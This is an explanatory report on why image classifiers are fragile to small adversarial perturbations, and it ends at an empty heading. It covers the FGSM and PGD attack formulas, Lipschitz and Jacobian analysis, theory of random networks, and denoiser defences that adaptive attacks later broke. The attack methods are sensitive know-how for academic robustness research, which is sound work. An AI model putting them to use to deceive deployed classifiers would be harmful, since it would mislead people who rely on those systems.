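# Why neural network decisions can be fragile, and why single units do not explain them

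## What does a neural network compute, and when is its decision fragile?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. This report deals mostly with image classifiers, which take in a picture as a list of numbers and return one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a breed of dog, or a type of vehicle. These classifiers do well on ordinary pictures, but researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make the same network return a different label. Other researchers try to explain a network's decisions by giving a meaning to each of its computing elements, so that one might stand for a wheel and another for fur. A small change to the picture can affect the label only through these elements, so any explanation of the label based on them has to account for how small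 changes affect them.

### From pixels to a label

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network processes the list in layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the total through a nonlinearity. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. For a whole layer at once:

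h = max(0, Wx + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, W is a table with one row of weights per unit, and b holds the biases. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. The vector h holds the layer's activations and is the input to the next layer. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

Activations can also be read in combination, by multiplying each unit's activation in a layer by a weight and adding the results. This weighted sum is v·h, and the set of weights v is a direction in that layer. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

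The last layer produces one number per label, called the logit, and usually applies no ReLU. The logit for label c is z_c = w_c·h, plus a bias if the network has one. Each label therefore has its own direction w_c. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the direction along which the network reads the evidence for that label. The decision is the label with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities but keeps their order, so it doesn't change the decision.

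A made-up network with two pixels, two units and two labels is enough to show a decision changing. The pixels are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5.

Unit A: max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) = 0.6

Unit B: max(0, 2x₂ − x₁) = 0.4

Suppose A's activation is the logit for "cat" and B's is the logit for "dog". The network answers "cat", with a lead of 0.2. Brightening both pixels by 0.05 raises A to 0.65 and B to 0.45, so the lead is still 0.2. Darkening the first pixel of the original image by 0.05 and brightening the second by 0.05 lowers A to 0.45 and raises B to 0.55, so the answer becomes "dog". Each pixel changes by 0.05 in both cases, and the only difference is the direction in which the first pixel changes.

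### How large is a small change?

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the input, and δᵢ for the change to pixel i. Two measures of its size recur in the literature:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The l2 size of a change to an image is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and the changed image. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any one pixel value, so a limit on it lets every value change at once, provided that none changes by much. The two measures can rank the same changes in opposite order. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, about 0.03, gives an l2 size of 1.74. Changing just one value from 0 to 1 gives an l2 size of only 1, but an l-infinity size about 32 times as large as that of the first change.

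Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for measuring changes to an image by their l-infinity size. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Current tests allow changes several times larger, with a looser justification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted the set of allowed changes to capture what looks similar to a person. They used the l-infinity limit as a natural stand-in and left better measures of similarity to future research.

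### Finding an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by optimisation, so that the network errs although the correct answer is the same as before. Stevinson and colleagues formally define it as an input within a distance ε of the original for which the network either changes its label (an untargeted attack) or returns one that the attacker picked (a targeted attack). This formal definition does not require the correct answer to stay the same. With photographs, researchers rely on a small ε to keep it the same. Stevinson and colleagues also built an artificial task, less realistic than photographs, in which they could recompute the correct label after every change.

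Both standard methods of search start from the loss, the number that training tries to make small. A usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. Its gradient ∇ₓL states, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens, and one backward pass through the network computes all of it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the signs:

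δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel gets brighter or darker by the full ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε = 0.05, this is the change that turned "cat" into "dog" in the toy network above.

This crude recipe works because many small changes can add up to a large one in a weighted sum. In a sum w·x over n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m, changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the l-infinity size of the change stays at ε. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of equal magnitude the typical shift is only ε·m·√n. For a 784-pixel digit, matching the signs shifts the sum 28 times as far as random signs typically do.

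Goodfellow and colleagues ran the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A classifier with no hidden layer misclassified 99.9% of the changed digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them easily. The researchers also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. This took a far smaller ε of 0.007, the smallest step of an 8-bit image in that network's scaling.

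Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with many short ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the nearest allowed value. Because a deep network is not a single weighted sum, the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD recomputes it at each step. FGSM is the one-step case. The search can end at different places, so researchers restart it from random points inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues did so 100,000 times for each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would seldom find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

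Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the network is right and no allowed perturbation makes it wrong. A single adversarial example proves that a decision is fragile, but researchers can't try every perturbation to prove that one is robust. Published figures therefore report the share of inputs on which the researchers' attacks failed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed.

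### Noise and optimised changes on the same digits

The experiment that gave adversarial examples their name came before both methods. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by l2 norm, that would make a network return a chosen wrong label while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. They approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser that balanced the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label. Their networks for classifying digits were small even for the time. Some had two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and some had no hidden layer.

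They reported size as the root mean square change per pixel, which for 784 pixels is the l2 size divided by 28. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Optimised changes of about 0.06 kept the digits legible but reduced accuracy to 0%. The 0% is partly a result of the method, because the optimiser kept going until the network erred on every image. The experiment's finding is that such small changes were enough.

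A comparison at equal size is fairer, and Szegedy and colleagues made that one too. Three networks erred on 2.0% to 2.1% of unchanged test digits. Noise of size 0.06 brought this to between 2.2% and 2.6%, and changes of about the same size, optimised for the network in question, to 100%. Nor were the changes peculiar to the network that produced them. Those optimised for one network caused 26.2% errors in a second network with different layer sizes and the same training data, and 5.9% in a third that had learned from entirely different digits. Enlarged to size 0.1, they caused 98% and 43%, against less than 3% for noise of that size. (The same paper contains a bound on how far each layer can enlarge a change, and a finding that random directions look as meaningful as single units.)

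These were tiny networks by present standards, but larger networks and better training data have not solved the problem. Salvatore and colleagues cite a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 94.78% accuracy on unchanged images and 0% robust accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) tested an undefended version of CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. An attack using 100 steps of PGD, with a limit of 4 brightness levels out of 255, reduced its accuracy from 62.2% to 0.0%. Their defence alters the picture again before classifying it. Over ten other datasets, average accuracy with this defence was 45.2% under attacks that ignored it and 17.5% under attacks that took it into account.

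Adversarial training, the best-studied remedy, trains the network on inputs perturbed to cause the largest loss, and it helps a good deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 had 93.6% accuracy on unchanged images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The 98 models on that test averaged 53.44% under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four strong models on ImageNet, the best of which fell from 79.7% to 62.3% under perturbations limited to 4/255. So even good defended classifiers lose 17 or 18 percentage points to changes that don't affect the correct label. The accuracies under attack are upper bounds, so the true drop may be larger.

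### What "fragile" and "feature" mean

Random noise rarely changed the decisions of the 2013 digit networks, but perturbations chosen to change them succeeded on every image tested. Someone who tested only with random noise could therefore declare a fragile network safe. Training with random noise also gave little protection against chosen perturbations. When Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added plus or minus ε to every pixel during training, the network still misclassified 86.2% of examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), compared with 89.4% without the noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

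An explanation can be fragile even when the label is not. Suppose an explanation lists the pixels or units that contributed most to a decision. The decision depends only on which logit is largest, and many different activation patterns can make the same logit largest. A perturbation might therefore rearrange the list without changing the label. If the top two logits are close, a perturbation might also flip the label while hardly changing the activations. Robust accuracy doesn't measure fragility to noise or the fragility of explanations.

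"Feature" causes more confusion, because researchers use it for different kinds of thing. In much of the work on adversarial examples a feature is a function of the input, a quantity that anyone could compute from the picture without opening a network, such as the amount of ink in the upper half of a digit. For Stevinson and colleagues, as for many who study the inside of networks, features are concepts that a network represents as directions in its activations. (Goodfellow and colleagues use the word for a single component of the input, such as a pixel.)

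Here "feature" means a function of the input whose value helps to predict the label, and "feature direction" means a direction in a layer's activations that represents some property of the input. Any direction v in the activations h(x) defines a function of the input, v·h(x), but that function is a feature only if it helps to predict the label, and a network may represent many properties that do not. A pattern in the data may also predict the label very well without having its own direction in a particular network.

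## How can successive layers enlarge a small change?

Even a single unit can add up many tiny changes into a large one, which is why the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues works. For example, a unit might have 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every input moves up or down by 0.01, the weighted sum shifts by 1.0 when the signs of the changes match those of the weights, but typically by only 0.01 when the signs are random.

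Whether a shift of 1.0 matters depends on how large the sum was before. Suppose that every input is about 0.5 and that the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture. Most of the sum then cancels, typically leaving about 0.5. The picture has an l2 size of 50 and the change has an l2 size of 1, so the picture changes by 2% and the sum by 200%. The change has size 1 both going in and coming out, so the unit does not enlarge it in absolute terms, but the unit passes on only a hundredth of the picture. A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are far stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", where steganography means hiding messages inside pictures.

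Training relates the weights to the pictures, which makes the weighted sum w·x larger. A classifier that decides by the sign of w·x changes its answer once the picture has moved a distance of |w·x|/‖w‖ towards the boundary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that small changes therefore suffice when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. It also shows that adversarial examples exist if the picture lies farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a trained model was still easy to fool. Their logistic regression model, which decides by a single weighted sum, told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%.

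### How far one layer can stretch a change

A layer has many such sums, and each responds to a different pattern of change. In the two-pixel network of the previous section, brightening both pixels by 0.05 raised both activations by 0.05, so the change kept its size. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second by 0.05 moved the activations by −0.15 and +0.15, three times as far. The factors 1 and 3 are the singular values of the layer's weight matrix. The matrix turns the circle of all changes of one l2 size into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-axes of the ellipse divided by the radius of the circle. With more pixels, the circle becomes a sphere and the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. The largest singular value, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change.

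The other parts of a layer do not add to this. The bias is the same before and after the change, so it drops out of the difference. A ReLU leaves two positive totals as far apart as they were, moves a positive and a negative total closer together, and turns two negative totals into the same zero. Many image classifiers also use max-pooling, which replaces each group of neighbouring activations with the largest one. The largest member of a group cannot move farther than the member that changed most, so pooling enlarges nothing as long as the groups do not overlap. (If they overlap, one changed activation can pass into several outputs.) For a ReLU layer, Szegedy and colleagues put the argument in one line, where r is the change:

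‖max(0, W(x + r) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖r‖

The largest factor by which a function can enlarge the distance between any two inputs is its Lipschitz constant. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as a measure of worst-case sensitivity. The line above proves that the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU layer is at most ‖W‖. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the factors multiply:

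‖change in output‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖r‖

Szegedy and colleagues calculated the factors for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Its full matrix would be enormous, but the layer acts on each spatial frequency separately, so the researchers could find the largest singular value at each frequency and keep the maximum. The last column below shows the product of the published factors.

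| Layer | Largest enlargement | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

No single layer enlarges a change more than 11 times, but multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound of about 790,000 times for the stack. This figure leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which divide activations by a measure of their overall strength. Szegedy and colleagues modelled these layers as x/(ε + ‖x‖²)^γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1, and found that they enlarge a change by a factor of at most ε^(−γ). Such a layer shrinks every change if ε is above 1, but it can greatly enlarge changes to weak activations if ε is tiny. The bound for the full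 network could therefore be above or below 790,000.

### Why a large bound proves little

If the Lipschitz constant of the logits is at most L, changing the input by r moves the difference between two logits by at most √2 · L · ‖r‖, so a label with a lead of g is guaranteed to survive every change smaller than g/(√2 · L). With a lead of 10 and L = 790,000, this safe size is about 0.000009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to a single value in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the guarantee covers no change that an ordinary image file could hold. A change just above the safe size would not necessarily flip the label, and Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not establish that adversarial examples exist.

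Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes the Lipschitz bound ten times larger. It also makes every lead (the gap between the highest score and the next) ten times larger, so the network labels every picture as before. A Lipschitz constant therefore helps in judging fragility only when compared with the leads.

Misalignment between layers is the larger difficulty. For example, two layers without ReLUs might each have singular values 3 and 0.5, tripling a horizontal change and halving a vertical one. Stacked directly, they enlarge a horizontal change 9 times, which equals the bound. If the activations are rotated by 90 degrees between the layers, a horizontal change triples, turns vertical and then halves, so it ends up 1.5 times as large. A vertical change halves, turns horizontal and then triples, so it also ends up 1.5 times as large. Changes in every direction are then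 amplified 1.5 times, although the bound is still 9. With a 45-degree rotation, the maximum amplification is about 6.5.

Unrelated directions often roughly align in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions they are almost perpendicular, so one layer rarely delivers a change along exactly the direction that the next stretches most. For example, a stack might have 30 very wide square layers, again without ReLUs, with random normal weights scaled so that a random change keeps its size on average. The largest singular value of each layer is close to 2, so multiplying them gives an upper bound of about 2³⁰, or about a billion, on how much the stack can enlarge a change. According to random matrix theory, the true maximum is only about 9. Trained layers are not independent, so training might line up their most sensitive directions, and how far it does so has to be measured.

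Bounds can also rank networks wrongly. Couellan (2019), in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*, trained a small network in four ways to predict Boston house prices, then added random noise to the test inputs. The network with the lowest bound, a product of layer norms of 7.66, had larger errors than one with a product of 12.31, which did best at every noise level. The experiment used one small dataset, and the errors also reflect how well each network learned the task, but the bound evidently did not determine the outcome.

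### The Jacobian at one picture

A Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of inputs, including lists of numbers that look like no photograph. The Jacobian describes what the network does near one particular picture. For a picture x, call a unit "on" if its total is positive and "off" if it is not. Let D_k(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For a network with K layers and no ReLU on its logits, the Jacobian is

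J(x) = W_K D_{K−1}(x) W_{K−1} … D₁(x) W₁

If a change r to the picture x switches no unit on or off, the output changes by exactly J(x)r, where each row of J(x) is the gradient of one logit with respect to the pixels. The largest singular value of J(x) is the most that the network can amplify a very small change to x. Computing it means multiplying the layers' matrices before taking the singular value, so the result accounts for both misalignment between the layers and the units that are off.

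In the toy network, which has one layer with a ReLU on both outputs, the largest amplification depends on the picture. At the original picture (0.6, 0.5), both units are on, the rows of the Jacobian are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the largest amplification is 3. At the picture (0.9, 0.3), unit B's total is −0.3, so B is off and its row becomes (0, 0). The largest amplification falls to √5, about 2.2, and brightening the second pixel twice as much as the first has no effect.

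An adversarial change is small but not infinitely small, so it may well switch some units on or off. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that people design ReLU networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train, and that attacks on a linear sum should therefore work on them too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by examining the regions of input space where a network is exactly linear. A picture and its adversarial version made with FGSM usually lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the linear explanation.

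The finding refutes the assumption that one linear region contains both pictures, but it is weaker evidence against approximate linearity. A wide layer has thousands of units, and switching one on or off may barely change the gradient, so a path can cross many regions while the network's response stays nearly linear. Testing for approximate linearity would require measuring how much the gradient changes along the path, as well as counting the crossings.

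### Growth and decay in random deep networks

The Jacobian requires a particular network and a particular picture. For networks with random weights and very wide layers, there is a theory of what happens on average. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, drew each weight from a normal distribution with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer before, and each bias from one with variance σ_b². The mean square of the totals entering the units then settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers. From there on, a small random change grows in squared l2 size by an average factor per layer of

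χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

Here φ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity, z is a standard normal variable, and E is the average over z. Larger weights raise χ directly. They also raise q*, which pushes the inputs of an S-shaped nonlinearity such as tanh towards its flat ends, where the slope is small.

If each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by χ = 1.2, thirty layers multiply it by 1.2³⁰ ≈ 237 and the distance itself by about 15. With χ = 0.8, the distance shrinks to about 1/28 of its original size. Poole and colleagues call the range above χ = 1 the chaotic phase, in which nearly identical inputs drift apart. Below χ = 1, in the ordered phase, any two inputs end up with the same activations. The distance cannot keep growing in the chaotic phase, because the outputs of tanh stay between −1 and 1. The correlation between the two inputs instead approaches a fixed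 level below 1, typically over about 20 layers. Simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer followed the predicted curves closely.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, found that the same χ governs training. Training passes gradients backwards through the layers, and their average squared size also changes by a factor of χ per layer. In random networks with 240 layers, gradients vanished exponentially in the ordered phase and exploded in the chaotic one. The researchers then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs. Training succeeded when the depth was no more than about six times a characteristic depth, which in the ordered phase is −1/ln χ. By this rule, χ = 0.8 permits about 27 layers and χ = 0.98 about 300.

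So a very deep plain network that trains well must have started near χ = 1, where a typical small change neither grows nor dies out. This counts against the idea that deep networks are fragile because every small change grows from layer to layer. Changes in special directions could still grow, since χ is an average over random changes, and the starting value of χ doesn't account for how training later alters the weights.

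The theory of Schoenholz and colleagues doesn't extend to ReLU either, because ReLU's output is unbounded and the activations may not settle at a fixed level. In a ReLU network without biases, half the units are on average active, so a layer multiplies the square of a small random change by σ_w²/2. It multiplies the square of the signal by the same amount, so the change stays the same size relative to the signal, whatever the weights' variance.

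### Residual connections and normalisation

Schoenholz and colleagues mention residual connections and batch normalisation as indirect ways of keeping signals alive through many layers. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). A change r in the input therefore changes the output by r plus the resulting change in g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant L, the block multiplies the size of the change by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. With L = 0.1, thirty such blocks can enlarge a change at most about 17 times and shrink it to no less than about 4% of its size. Thirty plain layers with the same L would shrink every change by a factor of at least 10³⁰. Residual connections thus help preserve small adversarial changes as well as signals. They don't limit growth, so if L is 3, each block can enlarge a change up to 4 times.

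Layer normalisation makes absolute sizes a poor guide to how much a small change will grow. It subtracts the mean of a layer's activations for the current input and divides by their standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1 enlarges most small changes about ten times, while dividing by 10 shrinks them about tenfold. Doubling all the weights and biases of the layer before doubles that layer's largest singular value but has almost no effect on the normalised result. For such networks, the product of the weight matrices' norms is therefore nearly meaningless, and the size of the change relative to the activations matters instead. After training, batch normalisation divides by fixed averages collected during training, so it amounts to one more fixed rescaling, which one could multiply into the neighbouring weights.

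### Fragile before any training

Several groups have proved that a tiny change to the input can flip the sign of the output even in an untrained network with random weights. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) considered inputs with d values and an l2 size of √d. The output is then typically about 1, and a single step of size about 1 along the gradient can flip its sign. That step is only about 1/√d of the input's size. The same effect occurs in the single unit with 10,000 inputs, where a 2% change outweighed the whole sum.

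The difficulty in deeper networks is that the gradient may turn during the step. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, dealt with it in two stages. They first proved that the output is very likely no larger than some constant, while the gradient is no shorter than another. If the gradient stayed as it was, a step of bounded length would therefore flip the sign. They then proved that the gradient barely changes anywhere in a ball around the input much larger than that step. To do so, they split the difference between two gradients into one term per layer, each depending on which units in that layer switch. The narrowest earlier layer limits how varied the nearby activations can be, and this keeps the terms small. With probability at least 1 − δ, the required change then satisfies

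‖change‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ c · √(log(1/δ) / d)

The factor 1/√d is 1.8% for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values and 0.26% for a larger one with 150,528. These percentages do not predict the actual size, because they leave out the constant c, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem applies only to networks of fixed depth in which no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others.

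Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. The earlier theorems left open whether extremely wide networks, which researchers often study because their behaviour simplifies, might be safer. Montanari and Wu showed that they are not, because as the number of inputs and the width both grow, the relative size of the necessary change goes to zero and the chance that it flips the sign goes to one. They needed to show only that the network responds almost linearly along the direction of its own gradient, which is less linearity than the earlier proofs needed. A single input fixes only a small part of the random weights, so they could treat the rest as still random when working out where a step along the gradient leads.

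Great depth can make a random network less sensitive to small changes. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random ReLU network has a fair chance of computing an almost constant function, whose sign no small change can flip. They do not know how sensitivity declines as networks approach that depth.

An almost linear response to many inputs is therefore enough to make a network fragile, even without learned features. But the theorems show only that the sign of a random network's output can flip, which doesn't count as a mistake because a random network has no correct answers. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay this close to linear after training. Montanari and Wu cite one result for trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it assumes at most √d training examples, which is 55 for photographs with 3,072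 values. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000.

A nearly linear network isn't necessarily fragile either. In the published version of their paper, Bartlett and colleagues point to a training method that keeps a network close to linear while making it robust to small changes in its input. This kind of robustness requires the gradient to be small relative to the output.

A separate geometric argument does not assume linearity. If each answer covers a sizable share of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on that surface lies close to a boundary between answers. Montanari and Wu note that this would explain why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a single gradient step finds them.

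### Why random noise seldom finds the sensitive directions

Random noise rarely produces a damaging change, even though one lies close to almost every picture, partly because of the shape of the Jacobian. A classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten logits has a Jacobian with ten rows, so at most ten of its singular values are above zero. In at least 3,062 of the 3,072 independent directions, a very small change has no effect on the logits. Random noise is spread across all 3,072 directions, so its typical (root mean square) amplification is at most √(10/3,072) times the largest singular value, or about a seventeenth of what an optimised change can reach.

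Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved a stronger statement about labels. If a picture lies a fixed distance from a flat boundary, the chance that random noise carries it across is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. They also measured how often noise changes labels in practice. For three datasets they trained separate networks to tell two classes apart, and for ImageNet they used the existing networks ResNet50 and VGG19. On each picture that their attack could flip, they tried 2,000 random perturbations with l2 sizes up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the smallest successful attack. They counted the picture as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed its label. The table gives the results on test images, with medians over the two-class problems for the first three datasets.

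| Dataset | Values per picture | Flipped by the attack | Of these, by noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

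Noise twice as large as the attack almost never worked, even with 2,000 attempts per picture. Noise ten times as large often worked on the small pictures but rarely on the large ones. The number of dimensions may contribute to this difference, although the ImageNet networks also differ in design and distinguish a thousand classes.

A flat boundary is a good explanation of why noise is so much less efficient than an attack, but it can't account for how often large noise succeeds. With 3,072 dimensions and noise ten times the distance to such a boundary, about one attempt in 70 million would succeed. Even 2,000 attempts per picture would flip only about one picture in 35,000, whereas noise flipped 41% on CIFAR-10. Either the real boundaries bend towards the picture in many directions, or the attack often missed the smallest change that would have worked, or both.

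The effect also depends on a gap between the pictures and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, while random noise keeps a constant chance of changing the label. So the networks that pass a noise test but remain open to attack are those with a modest safety margin. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with even large random perturbations barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

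## How much do small changes grow in trained networks?

The bounds for AlexNet's layers multiply to about 790,000, but they only cap the growth of a change. To find out how much a change really grows, researchers run a trained network on the original picture and on the changed one, then compare the activations layer by layer. A common measure is the relative change at layer l:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

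Here f_l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l for the original input x, and x′ is the changed input. In the two-pixel network, we can measure size by the sum of absolute values (the l1 norm). The change that turned "cat" into "dog" changed the pixel values by 0.1 out of a total of 1.1, or 9%, and the activations by 0.3 out of 1.0, or 30%, so the relative change more than tripled. Brightening both pixels also changed the input by 9%, but it changed the activations by only 10%.

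Dividing by the clean activations cancels a layer's overall scale, so doubling all its outputs doesn't change E_l. Adding a constant to the outputs does change it. If the toy network added 10 to both activations, E_l would fall from 30% to 1.4%, even though the difference between them, which determines the label, would stay the same. E_l also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so an attack that activates many new feature directions can have the same E_l as one that strengthens a few.

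### A cleaner picture with the same wrong label

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, took layer-by-layer measurements because of a puzzling result. To protect Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they built two denoisers, networks meant to remove the perturbation from each picture before it reaches the classifier. One squeezes the picture through a narrow bottleneck and rebuilds it, which loses fine detail. The other, a U-net, has side connections that carry fine detail past the bottleneck, and it estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. They trained both on 210,000 adversarial images to bring each picture as close as possible to the original, pixel by pixel.

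The table shows results for attacks computed on Inception v3, alone or together with two other networks. The limits are in brightness levels out of 255, and the pixel error is the l1 distance from the original photograph.

| Defence | Pixel error, limit 4 | Accuracy, limit 4 | Pixel error, limit 16 | Accuracy, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Bottleneck denoiser | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
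| U-net denoiser | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

Against the strong attacks, the U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly. The bottleneck denoiser removed less than 20% of the error but more than doubled the accuracy. Against the weak attacks, the bottleneck denoiser doubled the pixel error but more than tripled the accuracy.

The size of the error left by the U-net does not explain Inception v3's low accuracy on attacked photographs. The U-net altered unattacked photographs by 0.0150, and Inception v3 still labelled 75.3% of them correctly, against 76.7% without a denoiser. On weakly attacked photographs the U-net left a smaller error, 0.0140, but accuracy was only 20.0%. The remainder of the attack evidently still pointed in a damaging direction. The bottleneck denoiser probably destroyed more of the attack along with the photographs' fine detail,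 which would also explain why accuracy on unattacked photographs fell to 58.3% with it. When the attacks came from a different network, Inception v4, the U-net did better than the bottleneck denoiser at both limits.

Liao and colleagues then plotted E_l through Inception v3, averaged over 30 of the strongly attacked images. The U-net's output started much closer to the original than the adversarial image did, but the remaining change grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was nearly as large as the change from the full attack and much larger than the change from Gaussian noise. The adversarial images were expected to produce a large change at the top because the attack searched for one. The result for the U-net's output is more informative because the U-net had removed most of the pixel error. A ceiling may partly explain why the two changes were so close in size, since even two unrelated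 photographs differ by only a limited relative amount at the top.

The researchers next trained the same U-net to match the logits of the original photograph instead of its pixels. Accuracy rose to 75.2% under the weak attacks and 69.2% under the strong ones. The new denoiser's images differed more from the originals in pixels than the adversarial images did, but the change at the final layer shrank to about what random noise produced. The denoiser had learned to add a pattern that counteracted the attack. A version that matched the top convolutional layer placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition on adversarial defences.

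Liao and colleagues tested the denoiser only against attacks designed without taking it into account, as they acknowledged in a footnote. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and attacked it with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). With perturbations limited to 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen wrong label every time. The denoiser had suppressed the growth of perturbations like those in its training set, but not of many others. The layerwise curves are therefore good evidence of how one family of perturbations grows, but a low curve does not show that a network is safe.

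### Late jumps in convolutional networks

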